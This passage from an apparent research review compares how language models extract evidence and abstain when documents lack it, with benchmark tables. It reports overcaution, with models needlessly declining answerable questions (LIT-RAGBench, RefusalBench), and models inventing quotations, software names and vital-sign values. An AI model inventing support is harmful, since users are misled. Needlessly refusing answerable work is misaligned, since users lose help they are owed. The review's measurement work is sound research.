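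The looser search found at least 94% of the quotations from 11 of the 14 models. The other three, which are last in the table, are all lightweight models. An exact search would have missed 55% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations instead of 31%, so the choice of search matters a lot for some models. The 31% overstates how often the model invented quotations, because it includes paraphrases and any real sentences that the model credited to the wrong section. The software searched only the section the model had named.

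The last column covers quotations that are real text but have no bearing on the point, which makes it the closest to the example of the museum's entry prices. These were rare except in the same three lightweight models. Claude Opus 5's quotations were accurate but often too short to support the whole claim. For example, it wrote that a patient should take low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but its quotation gave the dose and the purpose without the week. The missing support was usually elsewhere in the sections the model had read.

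### Too many passages from short messages

Several smaller models had the opposite problem in a test on messages between patients and clinicians. *EPPCMINERBEN* (Fodeh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 752 messages, containing 1,933 sentences, from the patient portal at Yale New Haven Hospital. The prompt asked each model to read a sentence with its two neighbours, assign labels such as "information giving" or "shared decision-making", and copy out the shortest phrase that justified each label, not the whole sentence.

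The annotators had found evidence in these sentences, so the results show how models over-extract when evidence is present and don't measure whether a model abstains when there is none.

The table gives the results without worked examples. The last column is recall divided by precision, which equals the number of passages returned for each passage the annotators had marked:

$$\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}} = \frac{\text{right}/\text{relevant}}{\text{right}/\text{returned}} = \frac{\text{returned}}{\text{relevant}}$$

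| Model | Precision | Recall | Passages returned per marked passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.8% | 62.2% | 13.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.6% | 70.6% | 8.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.0% | 86.1% | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1% | 84.3% | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.7% | 89.8% | 1.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 27.0% | 54.6% | 2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 77.1% | 76.2% | 1.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 62.0% | 80.2% | 1.3 |
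| QwQ-32B | 79.6% | 55.1% | 0.7 |

Fodeh and colleagues attribute the low precision of the 3B and 8B Llama models to their tendency to reproduce large portions of the input. That can't be the whole explanation, because the scoring hardly penalises length. A returned passage counts as correct if it contains the marked phrase, however much else it includes, so a model could copy out the entire sentence once and still be scored as correct. The low precision must come from separate passages that matched nothing the annotators had marked. Some may have come from the neighbouring sentences, although the prompt included an instruction not to quote those.

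Others probably came from extra labels. Llama 3.2 3B assigned more than three times as many broad labels as the annotators did, and it had to give a phrase to justify each one. A phrase given for a label that doesn't apply is much like a false positive when the document contains no relevant evidence, but the scores don't count these phrases separately.

QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason step by step, was more cautious than the others. Fodeh and colleagues suggest that it often returned incomplete passages or extracted nothing without an unambiguous signal. Incomplete passages can't explain its low recall, because the scoring also accepts any fragment of the marked phrase. It returned only about 0.7 passages for each marked one and assigned about 0.7 broad labels for each one the annotators had used. It seems to have missed evidence mainly by failing to assign labels that applied.

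The smaller Llama models returned far more unwanted passages than the larger ones. But Qwen 2.5 1.5B was as precise as Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen 2.5 14B was more precise than either 70B Llama. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest recall in this test. In *LegalHalluLens*, however, it missed the most evidence of the four models tested on contracts.

Two worked examples helped some models. Llama 3.3 70B's precision rose to 74.3% and its recall fell to 84.0%, as one would expect if the examples taught it to return less. Llama 3.2 3B's precision rose to 22.3%, while Llama 3.1 8B got slightly worse on both measures. Without examples, Llama 3.1 8B had also scored zero at assigning labels, probably because its replies didn't follow the required format. It could follow the format once it had an example, but its precision at extraction was still only 24%, so bad formatting was not the main problem.

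### Copying Czech and Slovak text exactly

In *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?*, Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová (2025) tested whether models could copy evidence without changing it. They collected 186 Czech and Slovak claims from readers' comments on news sites and paired each with a highly relevant text. Two annotators independently highlighted the evidence in each text. Models with 4 to 685 billion parameters then had to return the shortest parts that supported the claim, copied character for character, including any grammatical errors.

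Mixtral 8x7B produced invalid output for 61.8% of the pairs, or about 115 of them, and Gemma 3 4B for more than half. Qwen 2.5 72B had the lowest rate. Jarolím and colleagues see a general improvement with size, but the exceptions are large:

- Llama 3.1 8B did about as well as DeepSeek-R1, which has 685 billion parameters.
- Llama 3.3 70B had a relatively high rate of invalid output.
- gpt-oss-120b also did unexpectedly badly.

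The worst model, Mixtral 8x7B, is another exception. Jarolím and colleagues treat it as an 8B model, one of the smallest, but it has about 47 billion parameters and uses about 13 billion of them for each word or piece of a word. By either count it is bigger than Llama 3.1 8B, which did much better.

Exact copying may depend less on size than on how well a model follows instructions and how much Czech and Slovak was in its training data. A model that tends to correct grammar will also fail, however good its reading comprehension. The number of quotations could matter too. If one altered quotation made the output for a pair invalid, a model with a 10% chance of altering each quotation would fail on 10% of pairs when it returned one quotation and on 41% when it returned five. Jarolím and colleagues don't say whether they counted this way.

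Here too, an "invalid" output isn't necessarily invented, because corrected spellings fail the test as well as made-up sentences. The paper doesn't report how many there were of each. Every text was relevant to its claim, so the test doesn't cover documents with no relevant evidence.

When the output was valid, the models chose evidence about as well as people did. The two annotators' selections had an average word-overlap F1 of 48 out of 100 with each other. Against one annotator's selections, DeepSeek-R1 distilled into a 32B model averaged 55 and Qwen3 14B averaged 56. Larger models did no better. The model averages leave out invalid outputs, which may have been on the harder texts.

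### Links between claims and evidence in research papers

In *Can AI Validate Science?* (Javaji, Cao and colleagues, 2025), the larger models did return more, but only with one style of prompt. Its benchmark, CLAIM-BENCH, has 100 papers on artificial intelligence from 2024, in which doctoral students marked claims and the evidence for them. Six models tried to find the same claims and evidence in three ways: doing everything with one prompt, finding all the claims and then all the evidence in separate stages, or searching for evidence for one claim at a time.

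The table shows how many links between claims and evidence each model made, along with its best published results for evidence.

| Model | Links, one prompt | Links, separate stages | Links, claim by claim | Evidence precision | Evidence recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 152 | 203 | 396 | 34% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 250 | 174 | 639 | 33% | 66% |
| Gemini-Exp-1114 | 194 | 84 | not run | 30% | 52% |
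| Llama 70B | 145 | 183 | 659 | 42% | 49% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 294 | 279 | 347 | 25% | 63% |
| Ministral 8B | 166 | 38 | not run | 31% | 52% |

Javaji and colleagues ran only one smaller model, Phi, with the claim-by-claim prompt, and it made fewer links than the three larger models. Phi made the most links with the other two prompts. The claim-by-claim prompt told the model what to return if it found no evidence for a claim. Every model run with it still made more links than with either of the other prompts, partly because each claim got its own search. Javaji and colleagues don't report how often the models answered that a claim had no evidence.

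Their account of precision is inconsistent. They write that larger models find more links "often at the cost of precision" while smaller ones are more consistent. But just before this, they report precision on claims of 60–68% for the larger models and 38–39% for the smaller ones. On evidence, the larger models were also slightly more precise on the whole, at 30–42% compared with 25–31%, with some overlap. According to the abstract, proprietary models consistently had better precision than open ones, but Llama 70B, an open model, had the highest precision on evidence.

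Precision is low here partly because people disagree about what counts as evidence. When a different group re-annotated 30 of the papers, the two sets of evidence had an F1 of only 66% and a Cohen's kappa of 0.30. A model that disagrees with the reference may have picked another reasonable sentence.

Some of the longest links may also have resulted from the software matching a quotation to the wrong place in a paper. The longest links for Claude, Llama and Phi span more than 2,200 sentences, but the annotators looked for papers of no more than 20 pages, and the example paper in the appendix has 667 sentences.

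### Invention when the information is missing

In all the tests above, the documents contained relevant evidence. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results could be worse for questions whose evidence is missing from the guidelines. Several studies in medicine and journalism give some idea of how often models invent text, though most looked at answers or summaries rather than quotations.

The clearest cases of absent evidence come from a small pilot described in *Using LLM-generated tools to extract information about reporting statistical software*. Four free chatbots had to name the statistical software used in five medical articles, two of which were narrative reviews that used none. Six of the eight answers about these two reviews named software anyway, and ChatGPT gave version numbers, such as SAS 9.4. DeepSeek and Grok each answered correctly for one of the two. Eight answers are too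 few to give a reliable rate. Even if they were independent, the true rate could be from about 35% to 97%. The chatbots also received only the articles' catalogue numbers, so they may have been guessing about text they had not opened.

Models seem to invent much less when they are given the papers. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) had models answer questions about research papers on microbes and cancer, then checked everything the models added to what experts had written. The additions were invented or distorted in 7 of 69 cases for GPT-5 Nano and 2 of 64 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but in none of the 62 cases for GPT-5 or the 51 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study doesn't separate invention from misreading, or report how often a paper lacked the requested information.

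Work from before 2025 found the problem in trial reports but gives little indication of how common it is now. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, a review covering publications up to 2024, lists missing information among the causes of invented content. Some models made up the number of participants. Others, trained on reports of randomised trials, described trial details when given papers that were not about trials, presumably because they had learned that such details are always there.

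*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a system in Taiwan whose model similarly filled gaps in health records, sometimes supplying an average body temperature that the record didn't contain. The developers told the model not to add values and had nurses check every note, but still considered the risk unacceptable and stopped using the model for vital signs. The paper doesn't report how often the model added temperatures.

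*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Asgari and colleagues examined 12,999 sentences from clinical notes written by models and found invented or unsupported content in 1.47% of them. This rate covers all sentences, so it doesn't measure how often a model invents something when an item is missing. If only 2% of the sentences concerned missing items and all the inventions were among them, the model would have invented something in nearly three quarters of those cases.

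A useful test would count only items that the source doesn't report. *Trial Files*, which checks summaries of clinical trials, has a suitable scoring rule. For example, if the abstract doesn't mention blinding, a summary that notes the omission is correct.

*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) tested three tools on questions about the proposed US ban on TikTok, giving each tool up to 300 documents. Of the 40 responses, 12 contained unsupported content. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT (running GPT-5) and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 13% for NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites its sources. The 12 responses contained about 36 unsupported statements, several of which included fabricated quotations. More often, the tools overinterpreted real documents, for instance by presenting a senator's opinion as fact.

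Jarolím and colleagues recommend preventing altered quotations by restricting what a model can write, as Signé and colleagues did with aircraft-maintenance documents. Buchmann, Liu and Gurevych (2024), in *Attribute or Abstain*, instead numbered the passages in long documents and asked only for the numbers. Either method stops a model from inventing wording, but when a document contains no relevant evidence, the model may select an irrelevant passage instead of inventing one. For three of their six sets of documents, Buchmann and colleagues gave full marks for an empty list and none for anything else when the annotators had marked no evidence. They then averaged these scores with those for documents that did contain evidence, so their results don't show how often the models abstained.

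## Silent documents compared with documents that come close

Two documents can both lack what a user asked for and still differ in how easily they mislead a model. The Harwick Museum's notice gives the price of entry but not of annual membership, while a soup recipe gives neither. If models abstain less often on the notice than on the recipe, a test's false-positive rate depends partly on which kind of document its designers collected. In most experiments that compare the two kinds, models answer questions rather than extract passages. These experiments show whether a model treats a text as containing an answer, which resembles deciding whether to extract a passage but is not the same decision.

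### A page that names only the broader category

Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *CLADE*, tested pages that give an answer only in broad terms. Their questions came from a database of the diseases that each drug treats or must not be given for. Each question offered five diseases and a sixth option, "Not enough information to tell". The model answered once with no text and once with a page taken from the drug's Wikipedia article and medical abstracts. There were three kinds of page:

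- a named page mentions the exact disease, such as familial hyperlipidemia;
- a family-only page mentions just the broader group, such as hyperlipidemia;
- a silent page discusses the drug but mentions neither.

The main analysis covers 481 questions whose wrong options were all close relatives of the right answer, so the family name gave little help in choosing an option. Of these questions, 215 had a family-only page and 160 had a silent page. The table shows how often three models chose the sixth option.

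| Model | Family-only questions, no page | Family-only questions, with page | Silent questions, no page | Silent questions, with page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32.1% | 55.3% | 59.4% | 83.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 6.5% | 18.1% | 11.2% | 45.0% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 34.0% | 43.3% | 47.5% | 75.0% |
| Average | 24.2% | 38.9% | 39.4% | 67.9% |

With a page, the models abstained 29 points less often on the family-only questions. But they had also abstained less on those questions before reading anything, so part of the gap comes from the questions themselves. Comparing the increases removes that part:

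$$(67.9 - 39.4) - (38.9 - 24.2) = 28.5 - 14.7 = 13.8 \text{ points}$$

The 95% interval for the average is 7.5 to 20.3 points, but the models vary widely, from 22 points for OLMo and 18 for Granite to only 1 for Qwen. Slightly more than half of the extra answers were wrong.

The silent pages were also shorter. Each was the first 800 characters of the drug's article, while the other pages could run to 1,800. Rayeed and colleagues largely avoided this problem in a second experiment, which used the same 130 questions throughout. They took the named page for each question and made two versions of it, one with the disease's name replaced by its family's name and one with every sentence that mentioned the disease deleted. The models abstained on 48% of questions after the deletion but only 31% after the replacement, a difference of 17.4 points (interval 11.5 to 23.6). Qwen showed the largest difference,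 abstaining on 70% after the deletion and 44% after the replacement, so the family name did affect it.

Some of these extra answers were more than blind guesses. Compared with the deletion, the replacement raised right answers by 12.3 points and wrong answers by 5.1. In at least 24 of the 130 questions, the family name could rule out some unrelated wrong options.

The results were similar for 900 questions about which species eat, hunt, live on or pollinate which others. One page said the caterpillars of the American painted lady butterfly feed on plants that include the genus *Antennaria*. The question was which species the butterfly feeds on, and all five options were species of *Antennaria*, so the page ruled out none of them. Without the page, all three models abstained. With it, Qwen still abstained, but OLMo chose *A. microphylla* and Granite chose *A. pulcherrima*, while the database's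 answer was *A. plantaginifolia*. Across all the species questions, only 22–28% of the answers models gave from family-only pages were right, compared with 20% for guessing among five options.

Qwen 2.5 14B, the largest model Rayeed and colleagues tested, abstained on 59% of the family-only questions and 86% of the silent ones, almost the same as the 7B model. Like the 7B model, it seems to have abstained less on the family-only questions even without a page, and the increase from reading the page did not differ reliably between the two groups. They don't report the replacement experiment for the 14B model, so how much the family name itself affects it is unknown.

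Multiple choice may also push models towards picking an answer, so Rayeed and colleagues asked 120 of the questions again without options, 40 for each kind of page. All three models abstained less on family-only pages than on silent ones, but with so few questions, none of the differences in the effect of the page was statistically reliable. No model gave the exact disease from a family-only page, but the models answered with the family itself in 17.5–45% of cases, depending on the model.

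That last result is the closest to evidence extraction. A model asked for passages on which disease lovastatin treats would probably return the sentence about hyperlipidemia, and many human annotators would accept it. The sentence is a false positive only if the request makes clear that a broad category of disease is not enough.

### Unrelated text compared with no text

An earlier study, *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations* (Wen, Howe and Wang, 2024), compared near-miss text with text on a completely different subject. The researchers gave six models questions from four collections, including SQuAD 2.0. They then removed the text that came with each question, or replaced it with the text for another question chosen at random. In the prompt, they told the models to answer "Unanswerable" if unsure.

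The table gives abstention rates for SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions, whose original paragraphs contain a plausible wrong answer. The rates in the last two columns are the original rates plus the published changes.

| Model | Original paragraph | No text | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 XL | 85.0% | 96.3% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 66.9% | 99.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 82.0% | 70.3% | 99.2% |
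| Vicuna 13B | 64.9% | 60.2% | 96.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.3% | 55.8% | 99.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.9% | 21.3% | 84.2% |

On the same questions, the average false-positive rate was 34% with near-miss text and under 4% with unrelated text. With no text at all, however, four of the six models abstained less than they had with the near-miss paragraph. When asked what a manual application of mathematical steps is, GPT-3.5 abstained with the original paragraph and with an unrelated one, but answered "Calculation" with no text. A model with no text probably answers from memory, whereas it can check the question against an irrelevant text.

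Flan-T5 showed the contrast most sharply on a set of medical questions with yes, no or maybe answers. It never abstained when given no text, but abstained on more than 90% of the questions when given unrelated text. A second set of medical questions, with only yes or no answers, was an exception, because no model abstained when given unrelated text. The models tended to answer "no" instead, and seem to have treated a lack of support for a statement as evidence that it was false.

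These models are old, but the newer results in *CLADE* also show that models abstain less often when the text comes close to answering the question. The difference in *CLADE* was smaller, probably because its silent pages still discussed the drug in the question and so were more closely related to the question than a random paragraph would be.

### Passages that a search system ranks highly

Many systems search a collection and pass the best matches to a model, so when the collection has no answer, the model receives whatever came closest. Thakur and colleagues built NoMIRACL to test whether models can tell if any of up to ten Wikipedia passages answers a question. In the 2024 version of their study, on questions where people had judged every passage irrelevant, the average false-positive rate over 18 languages was 17.4% for Mixtral 8x7B, 26.8% for Llama 3 8B, 35.5% for GPT-4 and over 80%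 for the Llama 2 models.

Thakur and colleagues suspected that the models failed because the passages were so similar to the question. They noted that false-positive rates were lowest in Swahili and Yoruba, whose small Wikipedias would offer fewer close matches. Their figures for Mistral 7B suggest another explanation. Its false-positive rate was lower in Swahili than in English (15% against 43%), but it also missed much more of the evidence (58% against 8%). Its d′, the measure of discrimination used above for contracts, was about 0.9 in Swahili and 1.6 in English. Mistral answered "I don't know" more often in Swahili whether or not the answer was there, perhaps because it handles Swahili less well.

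A later study provides better evidence for the suspicion. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, gave models one irrelevant passage at a time and told them to abstain if it did not contain the answer. They defined the distracting effect of a passage p for a question q as

$$\text{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{model abstains} \mid q, p)$$

This is the false-positive rate for a single pairing of question and passage. In all seven models tested, which had 3 to 70 billion parameters, irrelevant passages were more distracting on average when the search ranked them higher. Adding a second model to reorder the results made the irrelevant passages near the top even more distracting.

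The scores clustered near 0 and 1, so most passages misled a given model almost always or hardly ever. Amiraz and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write several kinds of near-miss passages. One example, for the question "When was Abraham Lincoln born?", gives the birth date of his son Robert. Others mention a wrong answer but deny it or call it uncertain, much like the columnist's remark about selling the museum's paintings.

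Changing the search method can change the false-positive rate even when the questions stay the same. In *A Reproducible Benchmark and Evidence-Retrieval Software Framework for Silicon Detector R&D Literature*, the system correctly abstained on all 12 unsupported queries in the main set when it searched by both wording and meaning. It produced more false positives when it followed links between related entities, such as a type of sensor and a measurement often made with it, though the paper shows these only in a chart. With 12 queries, the first method's true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 26%, and nobody checked every passage in the collection to confirm that the queries had no support.

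However, highly ranked passages do not always lead to false positives. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters five highly ranked passages that did not contain the answer. When told to abstain if the information was insufficient, the models answered at most 3% of the questions. One of them was Llama 3.1 8B, a slightly later version of the model that had a 26.8% false-positive rate in NoMIRACL. The two tests differ in languages, prompts and number of passages, any of which could explain the gap. Setiawan's passages may also have been on the right subject but seldom contained a plausible answer, whereas SQuAD 2.0's paragraphs include one by design.

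### Text that supports a wrong answer, and text that rules one out

Setiawan also tested passages with a false answer planted in them. For a question about who sang "I'm gonna run away from you", Setiawan replaced the singer's name, Tami Lynn, with Anne Archer in a passage. Setiawan gave the models one such passage alongside four irrelevant ones and instructed them to abstain if the information was insufficient. They still answered between 13.6% and 74.3% of the questions, depending on the model and question set, and 63% of these answers repeated the planted one.

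The edited passage is relevant to the question, and a model asked for passages about the singer should return it, so these errors would not be false positives in evidence extraction. The experiment shows that models asked whether the text is sufficient do not also check whether it is true, which is a different problem from failing to detect that evidence is absent.

The reverse case is a document that indicates a question has no answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested language models on questions that nobody can answer as asked, such as who won the 2030 World Cup, how many eggs tigers lay, or what the capital of Georgia is, which could mean the country or the US state. The models could search Wikipedia up to ten times. A language model then sorted the documents they found into those that supported an answer and those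 that indicated there was none. The table gives the range of abstention rates for six models, including GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini and Llama 3.3 70B.

| Documents found | Abstention rate |
|---|---|
| All supported an answer | 16–20% |
| At least as many supported an answer as signalled there was none | 36–57% |
| More signalled that there was none | 72–84% |
| All signalled that there was none | 89–99% |

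A signal of this kind is different from silence. If asked about membership, an extraction model should return the sentence "The museum has no membership scheme", but it should return nothing from the Harwick notice, which never mentions membership. The 16–20% in the first row doesn't measure silence either, because the documents there appeared to support an answer. The table therefore has no figure for documents that don't mention what was asked.

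The type of question may also explain part of the pattern. With search, the nine models in the wider study abstained on only 22% of the ambiguous or incomplete questions, like the one about Georgia, but on about 60% of the other two types. Articles about Tbilisi or Atlanta will seem to support an answer to the question about Georgia. When Xie and colleagues added ten invented documents for each question, all indicating that the question had no answer, average abstention rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%. They suspect that the search rarely ranked these documents highly enough for the models to see them.

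### Long documents

The pages in *CLADE* had at most 1,800 characters, and the SQuAD 2.0 paragraphs averaged 128 words. Deleting an answer from a text that short may leave little that could mislead a model, while a contract or medical record has many more passages that could. In *ClinTraceBench*, models abstained less when they read a patient's full record, but the full record added both length and text more closely related to the question, so either could explain the drop.

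*MUDDLE* (2026) has a design that could separate these two influences. It places the document that answers a question among others of 10 to 40 pages each, which are either on a similar subject or taken from unrelated questions. With two extra documents, the median total length is 84 pages for one kind and 86 for the other, so a difference in accuracy should come mainly from the subject. But the document with the answer is always included, so the test doesn't measure abstention. Repeating the test without that document would show how much more often text on a similar subject misleads a model than the same amount of unrelated text.

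### How the choice of absent cases changes the rate

The SQuAD 2.0 comparison gives an idea of how far a false-positive rate can move with no change to the model, the prompt or the questions. GPT-3.5's rate was 46.7% with near-miss paragraphs and 0.8% with unrelated ones. If m is the share of a test's absent cases that contain near-miss text, the expected rate is

$$f = m \, f_{\text{near-miss}} + (1 - m) \, f_{\text{unrelated}}$$

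For GPT-3.5, that is about 5% if a tenth of the cases are near misses and 24% if half are. Dividing cases into two kinds is a simplification, because a page about the right drug that contains no relevant evidence falls somewhere between them.

Differences between models are also harder to see when the evidence is obviously absent. Five of the six models that Wen and colleagues tested had false-positive rates below 4% on unrelated paragraphs, but between 15% and 47% on the original paragraphs. The order of the models hardly changed, and in *CLADE* the three main models came in the same order on silent and family-only pages. A ranking may therefore carry over between tests better than the rates do.

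This makes it risky to compare rates from different tests. In the AspectSim test, GPT-4o took each absent topic from a similar document, which probably produced many near misses. The contract tests used a fixed list of clause types, only some of which resemble other clauses. The 70–72B models had a false-positive rate of 27% on AspectSim, compared with 11.8% for GPT-5.2 on contracts. The difference could come from the models, the requests or the share of near misses, and neither figure separates near misses from silent documents.

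To estimate the false-positive rate for a particular archive, a person could read a sample of the cases where the evidence is absent and mark those that contain near-miss text. Measuring the model's false-positive rate separately on the marked and unmarked cases would then give an estimate for any mix of the two, including one where near misses become more common because the search system has improved.

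## Question-answering tests in which larger models do not abstain more

In the extraction tests, models with at least 4B parameters abstained far more often than the smallest ones, although on contracts the model series mattered more than size. In several question-answering tests, larger models did not abstain more often. Those results are hard to apply to extraction, because a model can answer a question from memory, whereas extraction requires it to find a passage in the document.

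### Judging whether a text is sufficient

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, sorted questions by whether the accompanying text was enough to answer them. They counted a text as sufficient if it supported a plausible answer, even a false one. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient. Judging sufficiency requires only the question and the text, not the correct answer.

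Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the definition. It correctly classified 107 of 115 examples that people had labelled (93%). Its published precision and recall imply that 4 of the 53 texts it classified as insufficient were sufficient.

The main comparison covered Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemma 27B, all 2024 models that newer ones have replaced. When the text was insufficient to answer the question, all four often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Claude abstained more than Gemini and GPT-4o but also gave fewer correct answers. Gemma, the smallest, gave the most wrong answers on two of the three question sets. When the text was sufficient, wrong answers were usually more common than needless abstentions.

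On questions that require combining two to four facts, two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, abstained 53.6% and 11.8% of the time, respectively. These rates cover both texts that were sufficient to answer the question and texts that were not. Both models read the same texts and are similar in size, so size can hardly explain the gap.

The large models abstained less when they had a text than when they had none. Claude's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini's from 100% to 18.6%. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any text may make a model more confident. Some of the fall is what a user would want, though, because many of the texts contained the answer.

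### Answering from memory

With insufficient text, the leading models still answered correctly 35–62% of the time. Labelling errors explain only a little of this. Some correct answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, where a guess has an even chance of being right. In other cases, the text contained part of the answer and the model supplied the rest from its training. For example, one text listed the actresses in a film, and the model had to supply the role one of them had played in a television series. Joren and colleagues think that, even without any text, the models could have answered most of the questions they got right.

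A larger model generally remembers more, so it has more reason to answer. Let k be the share of questions that a model answers from memory, and g the share of the remaining questions on which it guesses or is misled by the text. When the text is insufficient,

$$\text{share answered} = k + (1-k)\,g$$

Suppose a large model can answer k = 60% of the questions from memory, and an inadequate text misleads it into answering g = 10% of the rest. For a small model, k = 20% and g = 30%. The large model then answers 64% of the questions and the small one 44%. The large model abstains less, even though an inadequate text misleads it a third as often on questions it can't answer from memory.

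If a user asks both models to quote the passage that contains the answer, k no longer matters, because the answer has to come from the document rather than from memory. A model could still present a remembered fact as a quotation, but software can catch that by searching the document. If g stayed the same, the false-positive rates would be 10% for the large model and 30% for the small one, so the large model would look better. These invented numbers show how size could help with extraction and appear to hurt in question answering.

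### Questions about invented companies

If recalling facts from training hides larger models' advantage in abstaining, that advantage should appear when recall cannot help. For *LIT-RAGBench*, Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) wrote 54 questions about fictional companies, products and people, and supplied at least eight short documents with each. They made 54 unanswerable versions by removing the documents that held the evidence and leaving related ones, some of which shared keywords with the question. Six more questions had contradictory or incomplete evidence. The researchers prompted models to use only the documents and to say so if they could not answer.

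The 15 models included open models with 8B to 235B parameters and proprietary models of undisclosed size. The table averages the results for the Japanese originals and their English translations. Needless abstention is the share of answerable questions that the model declined to answer.

| Model | Correct abstention | Needless abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.8% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 6.5% |
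| GPT-5 mini | 90.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 79.2% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 90.8% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, standard version | 88.3% | 8.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.2% | 15.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.7% | 21.3% |

Here the larger models did abstain correctly more often. GPT-5 led GPT-5 nano by 12.5 points, and the 70B Llama led the 8B one by the same margin. The larger Llama also declined fewer answerable questions, so it was better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Itai and colleagues suggest that small models may decline answerable questions because they can't work out the answer, so their abstentions may reflect inability rather than caution.

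These results fit the memory explanation, but the test is small. The gap in needless abstention between the two versions of Qwen3-235B comes from 4 of 108 responses. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 15% of the answerable questions in Japanese and 37% in English, although the questions were translations of each other.

### Twenty datasets and the effect of reasoning training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about the effect of model size. It combined 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly, such as those about unsolved problems, future events and things that do not exist. It tested 20 models, and the open ones ranged from 7B to 405B parameters. The table shows some of the averages across datasets.

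| Model | Abstention on unanswerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68% | 74% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 51% | 75% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 66% | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training | 46% | 81% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 71% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B with s1.1 reasoning training | 43% | 80% |

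Meta's own Llama 3.1 models support the claim that size has "almost no effect", since a fifty-fold increase in parameters raised abstention by only two points. Size made more difference in the Tülu 3 models, which start from the same Llama 3.1 base models but have had different further training. The 70B version abstained 15 points more often than the 8B one, and the gap was 14 points at both of the earlier training stages for which Kirichenko and colleagues give results. Whether size helps therefore seems to depend on how developers train the model.

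Reasoning training lowered abstention by 20 points in one model and 28 in the other. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but then gave a definite answer. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, abstained on 66% of the unanswerable questions, so this drop is not inevitable. On contracts, thinking mode made Qwen3 slightly better at telling present clauses from absent ones.

Kirichenko and colleagues measure needless abstention through precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were appropriate, and find it close to 100% on most datasets. Precision depends on how many answerable questions a dataset has, so it does not give the share of answerable questions that the models declined. An 8B Llama model classified which responses were abstentions, and its labels matched human labels on 88% of a sample. It applied a broad definition, under which an answer with enough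 caveats could count as an abstention.

Only some of these datasets resemble evidence extraction. SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue and QASPER include questions that the supplied text doesn't answer, where the text is a paragraph, a set of passages or a research paper, respectively. Kirichenko and colleagues place these three in a group of 12 datasets called "underspecified context", which also includes mathematics problems with a missing premise and medical questions with no patient details. They show abstention rates for individual datasets only in charts, and the overall averages are a poor guide to them. In the Tülu 8B models, for instance, further training raised abstention on most kinds of question but lowered it on the underspecified-context group.

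Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025) tested missing answers more directly in *FaithEval*. They used a language model to rewrite the texts for about 2,400 questions so that the answers were missing, and instructed the tested models to reply "unknown" if the text did not supply an answer. The 18 models included open models from 3.8B to 104B parameters, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ming and colleagues conclude that larger models are not necessarily more faithful to the text, but this conclusion also covers two other tasks. In one, the right response is to accept a false text, such as one that describes wood as magnetic, and a model with more knowledge may do worse because it is less likely to accept the text. The missing-answer task includes no answerable questions, so it can't measure needless abstention.

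### Texts damaged in controlled ways

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, measured both kinds of error. They took 200 questions that leading models could answer and had language models alter the question or its text in one of 176 ways. The alterations fall into six kinds:

- ambiguity
- contradiction
- missing information
- a false premise
- the wrong level of detail
- a request for an opinion or prediction that facts can't settle

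For example, one question was when the East India Company took control of India. The altered version used "the company" instead, and its text mentioned both a Dutch company and the English one.

Each kind of damage came in three strengths. At the lowest, a careful reader could still answer the question, so abstaining counted as needless. Half the questions came with a single source text and half with ten passages. The table gives the two error rates for six of the nine leading models.

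| Model | Answered when it should have abstained, single text | Abstained needlessly, single text | Answered when it should have abstained, ten passages | Abstained needlessly, ten passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 62.8% | 6.0% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.1% | 36.7% | 29.7% | 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.9% | 32.2% | 47.0% | 26.4% |
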